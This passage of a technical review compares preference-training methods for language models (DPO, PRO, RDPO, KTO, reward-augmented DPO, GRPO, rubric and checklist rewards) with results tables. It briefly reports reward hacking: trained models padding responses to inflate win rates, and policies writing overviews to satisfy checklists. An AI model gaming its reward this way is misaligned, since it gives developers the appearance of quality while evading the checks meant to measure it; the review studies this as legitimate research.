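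Two random samples from a policy fall on the same side of its median quality half the time. The best and worst of four samples do so one time in eight, and the best and worst of eight less than 1% of the time. A developer who pairs the best of many samples with the worst therefore loses little by ignoring absolute quality. The loss is greater with only two responses per prompt, or with responses from other models, which may all be better or all be worse than the policy's own.

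### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose training makes the chosen response 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model and cuts the rejected one to 14% of its original probability. The log ratios are 2 and −2, so their difference is 4, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is 0.51. If the chosen response instead falls to 37% of its original probability and the rejected one to 0.7%, the log ratios are −1 and −5, which give the same difference and the same loss.

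*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) reports that researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of both responses in a pair. Both responses start out far more likely than a meaningless string of words, so changes to the model tend to make them less likely. Once the margin between them is large, the loss does not push their probabilities back up. Guo and colleagues also cite another explanation, that the two responses have similar representations inside the model, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. If so, pairs from a single policy are probably at greater risk than pairs from two different models.

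The lost probability goes to responses that nobody has judged. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, with DPO on Anthropic's conversations, its responses grew much longer and its win rate fell substantially as training went on. They interpret the longer responses as a sign of reward hacking, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

A fall in the chosen response's probability is desirable when both responses are bad, as in a pair scored (2, 1.5), but harmful when both are good, as in a pair scored (9, 8.5).

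### Restoring the missing part of the penalty

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to one part of the DPO loss. Let $d$ be $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios. For a single pair, the loss splits into two terms:

$$-\log\sigma(d) = -\frac{d}{2} + \left[-\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)\right]$$

The term $-d/2$ always pushes the margin $d$ up. The bracketed term is a penalty that pulls $d$ back toward zero, where the policy agrees with the reference model about the pair. When $d$ is large, the two almost cancel and training on the pair nearly stops.

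The penalty is the same whichever response won, so it could be computed for any two responses without a label. In the version of the loss for unlimited data, it covers every pair. Standard DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs, so the probabilities of a chosen and a rejected response can fall together without increasing it. If the penalty covered every pair, their fall relative to the unlabelled responses would increase the loss.

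Guo and colleagues prove that if the loss with the full penalty has a best solution, that solution multiplies the reference probability of every unlabelled response by the same constant $C$. Responses that win more often than they lose are multiplied by more than $C$, and those that lose more often by less. Since probabilities add up to one, when a prompt has just one labelled pair, the chosen response must end up more likely than under the reference model and the rejected one less likely.

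Nobody can add up a penalty over every possible response, so proximalized preference optimization (PRO) groups all the unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is whatever the labelled ones leave over. If the labelled responses have probabilities of 2% and 1%, the hyper response has 97%. A real response of several hundred words has a tiny probability, so the hyper response has almost 100% before and after training. In practice, the penalty therefore compares each labelled response's probability with what it was before training. For comparisons, one version of PRO is the same as DPO with added artificial ties between each labelled response and the hyper response.

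To test PRO, Guo and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, using either pairs or separate good and bad labels made from those pairs. The table gives each method's best result over a range of $\beta$ values.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | Following exact instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.7% | 4.87 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2 |
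| PRO on pairs | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0 |
| PRO on good and bad labels | 20.5% | 6.06 | 30.1 |

The difference on AlpacaEval could be due to chance, but the gain in following exact instructions is large. Picking the $\beta$ with the best test results makes every method look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use.

PRO determines how the responses' probabilities change, but it doesn't recover the missing information about how good the responses are in absolute terms. With comparisons, it still lowers the probability of the response scored 8.5 in (9, 8.5) and raises that of the response scored 2 in (2, 1.5). The version for numerical scores has the same problem because it subtracts the average score of the labelled responses, which turns both pairs into +0.25 and −0.25. More labelled responses per prompt would help. If the scores are 9, 8.5, 3 and 2, the average is 5.6, so PRO raises the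 probabilities of the responses scored 9 and 8.5. Using four scored responses per prompt instead of two raised the Mistral model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common misconceptions, from 45.9% to 49.5%, but made little or no difference on two of the other three tests.

### Adding the rating gap to the loss

Several methods add the rating gap to DPO. DPO with an offset (2024) requires a larger margin when the two responses differ more in quality. Margin matching preference optimization (MMPO, 2024) also builds the quality difference into its objective. Viano and colleagues derived two newer losses and proved guarantees for them.

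Their first loss, rating DPO (RDPO), comes from adding the rating $\hat r$ to the reward in the reinforcement learning objective. The usual derivation of DPO then goes through with one extra term. With $\Delta_\theta$ for the difference between the log ratios and $\Delta_{\hat r}$ for the rating gap, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta_{\hat r}\right)$$

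The extra term makes the policy separate the two responses further when their ratings are far apart. A smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more weight. RDPO has the same form as the margin loss that Wang and colleagues tested for reward models, except that the policy's log ratios replace the reward model's scores.

The other loss, maximum-likelihood RDPO (ML-RDPO), treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true difference in quality, with variance $V$:

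$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta) + \frac{(\Delta_{\hat r} - \beta\,\Delta_\theta)^2}{2V}$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second term pulls the policy's margin $\beta\,\Delta_\theta$ toward the rating gap, more strongly when $V$ is small. It also corrects margins that are too large, which RDPO does not do.

The next table applies the losses to the three pairs, using the settings that worked best for Viano and colleagues on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The weight is how strongly a pair pushes its two responses apart, with a maximum of 100%.

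| Pair | DPO weight at the start | RDPO weight at the start | DPO weight once the margin is 3 | RDPO weight once the margin is 3 | Margin with the lowest ML-RDPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 8.5) | 50% | 62% | 5% | 8% | 0.5 |
| (2, 1.5) | 50% | 62% | 5% | 8% | 0.5 |
| (9, 2) | 50% | 99.9% | 5% | 98% | 7.0 |

Both losses treat (9, 2) differently from (9, 8.5) and (2, 1.5), but they treat the latter two pairs the same because the rating gap is 0.5 in both. ML-RDPO at least limits the damage on close pairs, since it stops separating the responses once the margin reaches 0.5. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that their losses don't use the individual ratings, and leave a method that does to future work.

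### What accurate ratings add

The earlier Fisher information figures showed that comparisons give little information about the size of a large reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response wins about once in 1,100 comparisons if the gap is 7, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. Telling these gaps apart takes thousands of comparisons, while accurate ratings show the difference immediately.

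The same effect appears in the guarantees of Viano and colleagues. For methods that use only comparisons, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with $R$, the largest possible reward. For ML-RDPO, the bound on the policy's shortfall from the best one is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min\{e^{R}R^2,\; R^2 + V\}}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. The exponential disappears when the ratings are accurate enough to make $R^2 + V$ the smaller of the two. Ignoring constants that the theorem leaves out, this happens when $V$ is below $R^2(e^R - 1)$, which is about 1.7 for $R = 1$ and 172 for $R = 3$. Ratings can therefore be very noisy and still help if responses differ widely. If the whole range of quality is narrow, they have to be much more accurate, and there is less to gain from them.

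RDPO's advantage disappears when the average squared error of the rating gaps is larger than the error DPO would make by learning from the comparisons alone. DPO's error shrinks as the number of pairs grows, so inaccurate ratings help mainly when a developer has few pairs. The guarantee also assumes that the developer sets $\beta_1$ based on the sizes of the two errors, which are usually unknown.

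### Experiments with accurate and corrupted ratings

Viano and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B models on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the models' responses with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. RDPO did best on Arena Hard with all three models. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO did best with Mistral and Zephyr, while RPO, an earlier method that also uses the rating gap, did best with Llama. In each of the six tests, the best method used both comparisons and ratings.

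The results depend heavily on how much weight the loss gives the ratings. Viano and colleagues tried five settings for each method on Zephyr-7B, whose win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.1% before preference training.

| $\beta_1$ for RDPO | Win rate | $V$ for ML-RDPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
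| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

Both methods did worse than the starting model at the setting that relies least on the ratings, where they are most like DPO. This suggests that the standard DPO settings did not suit this model well, so better tuning might have reduced DPO's disadvantage.

Viano and colleagues tested RDPO with noisy ratings by swapping the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in 10% and then 30% of the pairs. RDPO quickly got worse with $\beta_1 = 1/40$, but the swaps hardly affected it with $\beta_1 = 1/10$. Adding random noise to the scores gave a similar result. A developer with unreliable ratings can therefore still use RDPO, but should start with a larger $\beta_1$ and test it on a small scale.

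ML-RDPO can train on data in which only some pairs have ratings, because it applies each of its two terms to the pairs that have the data for it. With Mistral-7B, it did better than DPO even when only half the pairs had ratings. RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair, so the developer would first have to train a model to predict any missing gaps.

### Labelling single responses as good or bad

A developer who wants to use the absolute level can drop the pairs and label each response separately. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable. Its name, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on another preference method, writes the loss for one response as

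$$\ell(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the response's log ratio, and the reference point $z_0$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A developer who has many more labels of one kind can compensate by adjusting the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. Training raises the log ratios of desirable responses and lowers those of undesirable ones, and this effect weakens as a response's log ratio moves far from $z_0$ in either direction.

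If 5 is the dividing line between good and bad, KTO treats all three pairs as a developer would want. It raises the probability of both responses in (9, 8.5), lowers the probability of both in (2, 1.5), and raises the 9 and lowers the 2 in (9, 2). But its labels don't show that the 9 is better than the 8.5.

This is a serious limitation when all the responses come from one policy. If every response to a prompt has the same label, the first updates on them cancel out on average, because training can't make all of a policy's samples more likely at once. KTO learns about a prompt only if some of its responses fall above the dividing line and others fall below it. A developer whose policy nearly always scores between 5 and 6 would have to move the line to about 5.5.

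When the line is in the middle, noise affects KTO about as much as it affects comparisons derived from scores. In the earlier example, where the responses have a spread of 0.3 points and the scorer has an error of 0.6, the scorer puts a response on the right side of the line 65% of the time, which is also how often its scores rank two random samples correctly. If the line is far from the middle, almost every response gets the same label.

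Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that it matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. In the main comparison, however, they split existing preference pairs and labelled each chosen response desirable and each rejected one undesirable. Two responses that scored 9 and 8.5 would therefore have received opposite labels. These results show that the loss works well, but not that absolute labels add information.

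In the same study, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested an even simpler method. They gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one a reward of −1, then trained on them with a form of reinforcement learning that samples no new responses. Surprisingly, this did as well as DPO on all the models except the largest, Llama-30B, though it was sensitive to its settings.

Later results for KTO are mixed. On UltraFeedback, Guo and colleagues found that it did about as well as DPO on AlpacaEval (17.4% vs. 18.4%) and better on MT-Bench (5.98 vs. 5.52). KTO can also lead to reward hacking. When they used it to train Pythia-6.9B with $\beta = 0.1$, the average response length rose from 114 to 236 during training, and the win rate fell by 6.6 points.

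KTO can also perform poorly when good responses are rare. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desirable responses, KTO's win rate was only 22.6%, and the model often repeated meaningless words. PRO's win rate was 5.6%, but it rose to 57.2% after they strengthened its penalty. When they discarded 99% of the undesirable responses instead, both methods had win rates between 48% and 51%. A developer whose policy rarely produces good responses should not expect KTO to work without careful tuning.

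KTO's main attraction is that its labels are easy to collect. An app can get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user who has seen only one response. But users have different standards, so the same response may be desirable to one and undesirable to another.

### Training on the score itself

*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced reward-augmented training, which keeps both the pairs and the scores. The prompt states a target score, and each pair becomes two training examples with different targets. For a pair scored 9 and 8.5, the policy learns to prefer the response scored 9 when the target is 9, and the response scored 8.5 when the target is 8.5. After training, the developer always sets the target to 10.

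From a pair scored 2 and 1.5, the policy learns that the chosen response is an example of a 2, not of good work. Plain DPO cannot make this distinction. Suppose three responses to a prompt have scores of 9, 1 and 0, and the data include only two comparisons, in which the 9 and the 1 each beat the 0. Zhang and colleagues point out that DPO can then divide the probability between the 9 and the 1 in any proportion.

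The method may also reduce the effect of close pairs. Requests for a 9 and for an 8.5 are nearly the same prompt but train the policy toward opposite preferences, so their effects should largely cancel. When the scores are 9 and 2, the two requests are far apart, and the policy can learn what distinguishes them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, again with GPT-4's scores.

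| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, before | After DPO | After reward-augmented DPO | Arena Hard, before | After DPO | After reward-augmented DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 18.8% | 26.0% | 17.0 | 17.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20.9% | 21.5% | 31.2% | 24.3 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 26.9 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% | 42.8 | 35.8 | 43.9 |

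Doubling the number of examples explains little of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues used only half the prompts, which gave Qwen2-7B the same number of training pairs as plain DPO, the model still scored 29.6% on AlpacaEval. Part of the gain comes from asking for a response that scores 10, which raised the plain DPO model's score from 21.5% to 24.4% without any new training. The reward-augmented model had learned to respond to the requested number, since its score fell from 31.2% to 25.6% when it was asked for a 6 instead of a 10.

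On UltraFeedback's test prompts, DPO also substantially lowered the probability of good rejected responses (those with scores of at least 5), while reward-augmented training lowered it much less. But this difference may not explain much of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues left out the examples that taught the policy to produce high-scoring rejected responses, the AlpacaEval score fell only from 31.2% to 29.4%, a drop that could be due to chance.

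The method worked even without GPT-4's scores. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with ordinary DPO, used its log ratios to score the same responses, and then trained the original model again with those scores in the prompts. The resulting model reached 32.6% on AlpacaEval, slightly more than the one trained with GPT-4's scores. This is puzzling because scores from a DPO model come entirely from comparisons and include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so they don't indicate whether both responses are good, as in (9, 8.5), or both are bad, as in (2, 1.5). The gain may therefore come mostly from teaching the policy to tell better responses from worse ones on request, and less from teaching it how good they are.

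Reward-augmented DPO also worked on a policy's own responses, even with a weak judge. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 22.9% on AlpacaEval, and paired the best with the worst. With PairRM, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, ordinary DPO reached 41.8%, reward-augmented DPO reached 48.2%, and a version that used only the chosen responses' scores reached 44.7%. With ArmoRM, which is 20 times larger and much more accurate, ordinary DPO reached 42.3% and the version that used only the chosen responses' scores reached 48.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge rejects good responses more often, which makes it more useful to keep learning from the rejected ones. A KTO model that other researchers trained from the same starting model, on responses ranked by PairRM, scored 33.1%.

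## Reinforcement learning from scores

Reward-augmented DPO uses absolute scores, but it trains on responses the developer has already collected. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new response before the next update, so the developer must have a scorer that can quickly judge any response, including kinds nobody has seen before.

People are too slow to score every response directly during reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to fix software bugs, with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per training step, or 512 attempts per step and about 138,000 in a run of 270 steps. Raters who took 10 seconds per response, as in the image-caption experiment, would need almost an hour and a half per step. Lawyers filling in rubrics would need 40 hours per step.

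If the task has a checkable answer, a program can give the score, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the right one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Other tasks need a reward model or an AI judge, so human judgment enters only indirectly, through the reward model's training labels or the judge's rubric. Pan and colleagues point out that consulting a judge throughout training adds considerable cost, and they instead generate their on-policy pairs in one batch before DPO.

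In return, the policy gets feedback on what it produces now. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates the difference with a problem that has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model never writes C, and the only comparison in the data is one in which A beats B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss, because it never writes B and the loss does not include C. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, would not produce this policy. Its KL penalty covers the policy's own responses, and the penalty for writing something that the reference model never writes is infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty is never infinite. But a policy that drifted toward C would also start sampling it, and the scorer could then give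 C a low score.

### From scores to updates

The simplest reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose is REINFORCE. The policy samples $K$ responses to a prompt, and the update moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y_i$ more likely. The advantage $A_i$ sets how far to move, and a negative advantage makes the response less likely. If a developer used raw scores from 1 to 7 as advantages, each update would make every sampled response more likely, and only the average over many samples would favour the better ones. Practical algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from each score, an estimate of what the policy normally scores on that prompt.

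PPO trains a second model to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids the second model by comparing each response with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. In practice, a small constant added to $\sigma$ prevents division by zero.

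For scores of 5, 5, 6 and 5, the mean is 5.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The third response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 = 1.73$, and the others get $-0.25/0.43 = -0.58$. The table adds three more groups. Its last column omits the division by $\sigma$, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

| Scores | GRPO advantages | Score minus mean only |
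|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 6, 5 | −0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 | −0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 7, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 | −1.5, −1.5, 4.5, −1.5 |
| 2, 4, 5, 7 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 | −2.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 |

GRPO uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the advantages, so a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, works as well as one with a fixed scale. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the overall size of the gaps. If all the other responses are tied, a response that scores six points higher gets the same advantage as one that scores one point higher. With only two responses, unequal scores always give advantages of +1 and −1, so a comparison would be enough.

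When responses are similar in quality, a single rating error can determine the whole update. Suppose all four responses deserve a 5 and the scorer mistakenly gives the third a 6. The correct update is zero, but GRPO pushes as hard toward the third response as it would if the scores were 1, 1, 7 and 1. A one-point error matters much less in a group that deserves 2, 4, 5 and 7. If the scorer gives the second response a 5 instead of a 4, the advantages become −1.54, 0.14, 0.14 and 1.26. Training then pushes slightly toward the second response instead of slightly away from it, but still favours the best response and penalizes the worst.

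Random errors partly cancel over a long run because they push in different directions on different prompts, but a scorer's consistent preferences do not. If the responses to a prompt are equally good and the scorer slightly prefers long ones, the update depends entirely on length. Leaving out the division by $\sigma$ reduces this problem because small score gaps then produce small updates.

When all the scores in a group tie, the computation that went into sampling and scoring is wasted. Mistral-7B gave about 80% of its own samples a 4 out of 5 when Xu and colleagues had it judge them. If every response had an 80% chance of a 4, independently of the others, all the scores would be 4 in 41% of groups of four, but in only 3% of groups of 16. Larger groups and finer scales both make such ties less likely, but a finer scale also lets smaller errors break a tie, and GRPO gives those errors full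 weight.

### Scores from rubrics and checklists

Because the scorer matters so much, several research groups have tried to improve on a plain rating by breaking the judgment into parts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, sampling 16 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses using a rubric that a language model had written for each question, usually from a reference answer. The rubrics had about 7.5 criteria on average.

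One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The formula gives 780 units for the full deficit, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The two essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 units. Other criteria include showing the calculation steps and explaining why only part of the deficit should be corrected.

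Gunjal and colleagues turned a rubric into a score in two ways. In the first, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the score is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

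The overall rating worked better, perhaps partly because a judge who gives one can rate a response low for a single dangerous error. On the bicarbonate question, a response that did the arithmetic correctly but recommended all 780 units at once could still earn about half the points with these weights, although following it might harm the patient.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with simpler ratings by training on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and testing on 1,000 others. They used GRPO for every row except the first.

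| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating by a judge who also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with an AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rating with an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over plain ratings came from giving the judge a reference answer or a rubric to check against. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than ratings with a reference answer, but it scored 32.0% and the ratings with a reference answer scored 31.7%. Rubrics have a much clearer advantage over plain ratings, and a strong model is not needed to write them. The policy trained with rubrics by Qwen-7B-Instruct, a small model that saw no reference answers,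 still reached 31.9%.

HealthBench grades responses with rubrics, so it resembles training with rubrics. In the Alpaca-7B experiments, too, each kind of label did best on a test that resembled it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, training with rubrics beat training with plain ratings by only 7% in relative terms.

Rubrics can also work alongside checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study that used checkable rewards for questions with one right answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

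Gunjal and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on comparisons. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They call their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, but it uses the scores only to build pairs for ordinary DPO. Their results therefore show which scorer picks better pairs, but provide little evidence about how the scores would work in GRPO.

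Viswanathan and colleagues used a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, to write checklists for 130,000 real user requests. The model first read responses of varying quality from smaller models, then listed the ways a response could fail as weighted yes-or-no questions. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each request. The large model scored each response on every checklist question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check an item, such as a required keyword, its result also counted. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.

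The other rows in the table are for two conventional reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and for the same large model giving 25 overall scores without a checklist. FollowBench and InFoBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two benchmarks measure general quality.

| Scorer that chose the pairs | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted |
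|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| AI judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| AI judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The paper's title overstates these results, since Skywork did better on both tests of general quality. The evidence that checklists work better than plain ratings is stronger, because the same judge did better with a checklist on all four benchmarks. Without one, it sometimes missed obvious differences. For example, it gave 100 both to a perfect Spanish translation of a greeting and to a string of fragments from several languages.

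A scorer that ranks existing responses more accurately does not reliably train a better policy. On the Chat-Hard part of RewardBench, Skywork picked the better response in 89.9% of pairs and the checklists in 80.7%. Yet training with Skywork lowered the policy's FollowBench score, while training with the checklists raised it.

Policies can also exploit a checklist. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they gave every checklist an extra criterion, that the response must address the request directly. Scoring took about four days on eight H100 processors. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

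### Comparisons turned into scores

Comparisons can also supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues used them this way to train software agents. Their basic reward was 1 if an attempt to fix a bug passed the tests and 0 if it failed. If a policy makes eight attempts at each task and solves a task 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 43% of groups. The policy learns nothing from those groups, even though one attempt may have found the right file and nearly fixed the bug while another edited unrelated code.

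Wu and colleagues had the policy compare its own failed attempts at the same task, two at a time. They gave it a summary of each attempt's actions and their results, along with the correct fix, which it did not have while working on the task. The policy then picked the attempt that made better progress and rated its preference as slight, clear or strong.

Eight attempts make 28 possible pairs, but the method compares only 20. It arranges them like a Swiss-system chess tournament, in which nobody is knocked out and players meet opponents with similar results. In each round, the method sorts the attempts by their number of wins and pairs neighbours, avoiding pairs that have already met where it can. For $n$ attempts the number of rounds is

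$$T = \min\big(\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 2,\; n-1\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Eight attempts therefore play five rounds of four comparisons. The saving grows with the group, since 16 attempts would need 48 comparisons instead of 120. For groups of two, three, four or six, the schedule covers every pair. Matching attempts with similar records also concentrates the comparisons on close pairs, which are the most informative.

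A Bradley-Terry model then converts the results into one number per attempt, counting a strong preference three times as much as a slight one. Wu and colleagues rescale these numbers within the group. They treat attempts within half a standard deviation of the average as ties and give them no bonus. The others receive a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15. A failed attempt therefore never scores more than 0.15, while one that passes the tests always scores 1.

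These rewards stay small because, in their main runs, Wu and colleagues only subtracted the average score of the other seven attempts from each attempt's score. They did not use GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts fail and the best gets 0.15. The bonuses and penalties add up to zero, so the other seven average about −0.02 and the best attempt's advantage is 0.17. An attempt that passes while the other seven fail gets an advantage of 1. GRPO would have rescaled both groups to the same spread, so the policy's judgments of failed attempts would have counted as much as the test results.

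The table gives the share of tasks solved on two sets of real software issues, averaged over three evaluations of each model.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | With comparisons | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

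The gains are small but consistent. Wu and colleagues report variation only between evaluations of the same trained model, so it is unclear how much the gains would change if they repeated the training. Two other results make chance or extra computing less likely to explain the gains. Random bonuses of the same size left accuracy at 30.9%. The comparisons raised the 14-billion-parameter model's training time by about 20%, but training on tests alone for 48% more steps helped less.

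The comparisons were noisy. At regular intervals, Wu and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.5, judge 200 of the same pairs. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 macro F1, where random choices would score about 0.5. The comparisons still improved training when the tests gave no signal.

Wu and colleagues also tried scoring each attempt separately with a rubric, which needs only eight judgments per group, and saw no clear improvement in preliminary tests. They did not tune the rubric method further, so this is weak evidence that comparing is better. They chose comparisons because a judge comparing attempts at one task does not need a scale that means the same thing across tasks. GRPO and similar algorithms don't need such a scale either.

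### DPO against reinforcement learning on the same data

Wang and colleagues made an early comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning in their HelpSteer2 experiments. They trained the same starting model with DPO on direct comparisons, with scaled DPO, which gives stronger preferences more weight, and with PPO and REINFORCE on scores from their best reward model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | MT-Bench |
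|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.4% | 52.8% | 8.66 |
| Scaled DPO | 41.0% | 52.9% | 8.74 |
| PPO | 43.8% | 58.6% | 8.74 |
| REINFORCE | 57.6% | 85.0% | 8.98 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on new responses with a reward model is important. REINFORCE did far better than DPO, but the two differed in several ways. DPO trained on a fixed set of responses, while REINFORCE trained on responses from the current policy. The reward model had also learned from both ratings and comparisons, so REINFORCE benefited from labels that DPO never used.

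The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered even more than the choice between DPO and PPO. PPO and REINFORCE used the same reward model and both sampled new responses, but REINFORCE scored 26 points higher on Arena Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO did worse because its learned baseline can be inaccurate. Their version of REINFORCE sampled four responses per prompt, and the baseline for each response was the average score of the other three.

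Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, held more of the setup constant, using the same code, prompts and Qwen 2.5 model family for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for imitation of correct answers. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead of GRPO, at 34.0% against 32.5%. On harder competition problems, the five methods tested on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored within about half a percentage point of each other.

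Li attributes about nine points to online training, but the runs differed in both the freshness of the samples and the format of the feedback. DPO learned from pairs that the model had generated before training, while GRPO learned from correctness scores on groups of four new answers. Online sampling did not guarantee success either. Two other variants of GRPO reached only 39.6% and 5.2% on the grade-school problems at an early checkpoint of the same model. Li did not run online training on the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

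### Fresh samples matter more than the label format

Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two effects by running DPO on fresh samples as well. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For chat prompts, one reward model scored all the responses. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO used them only to pick the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and DPO paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one.

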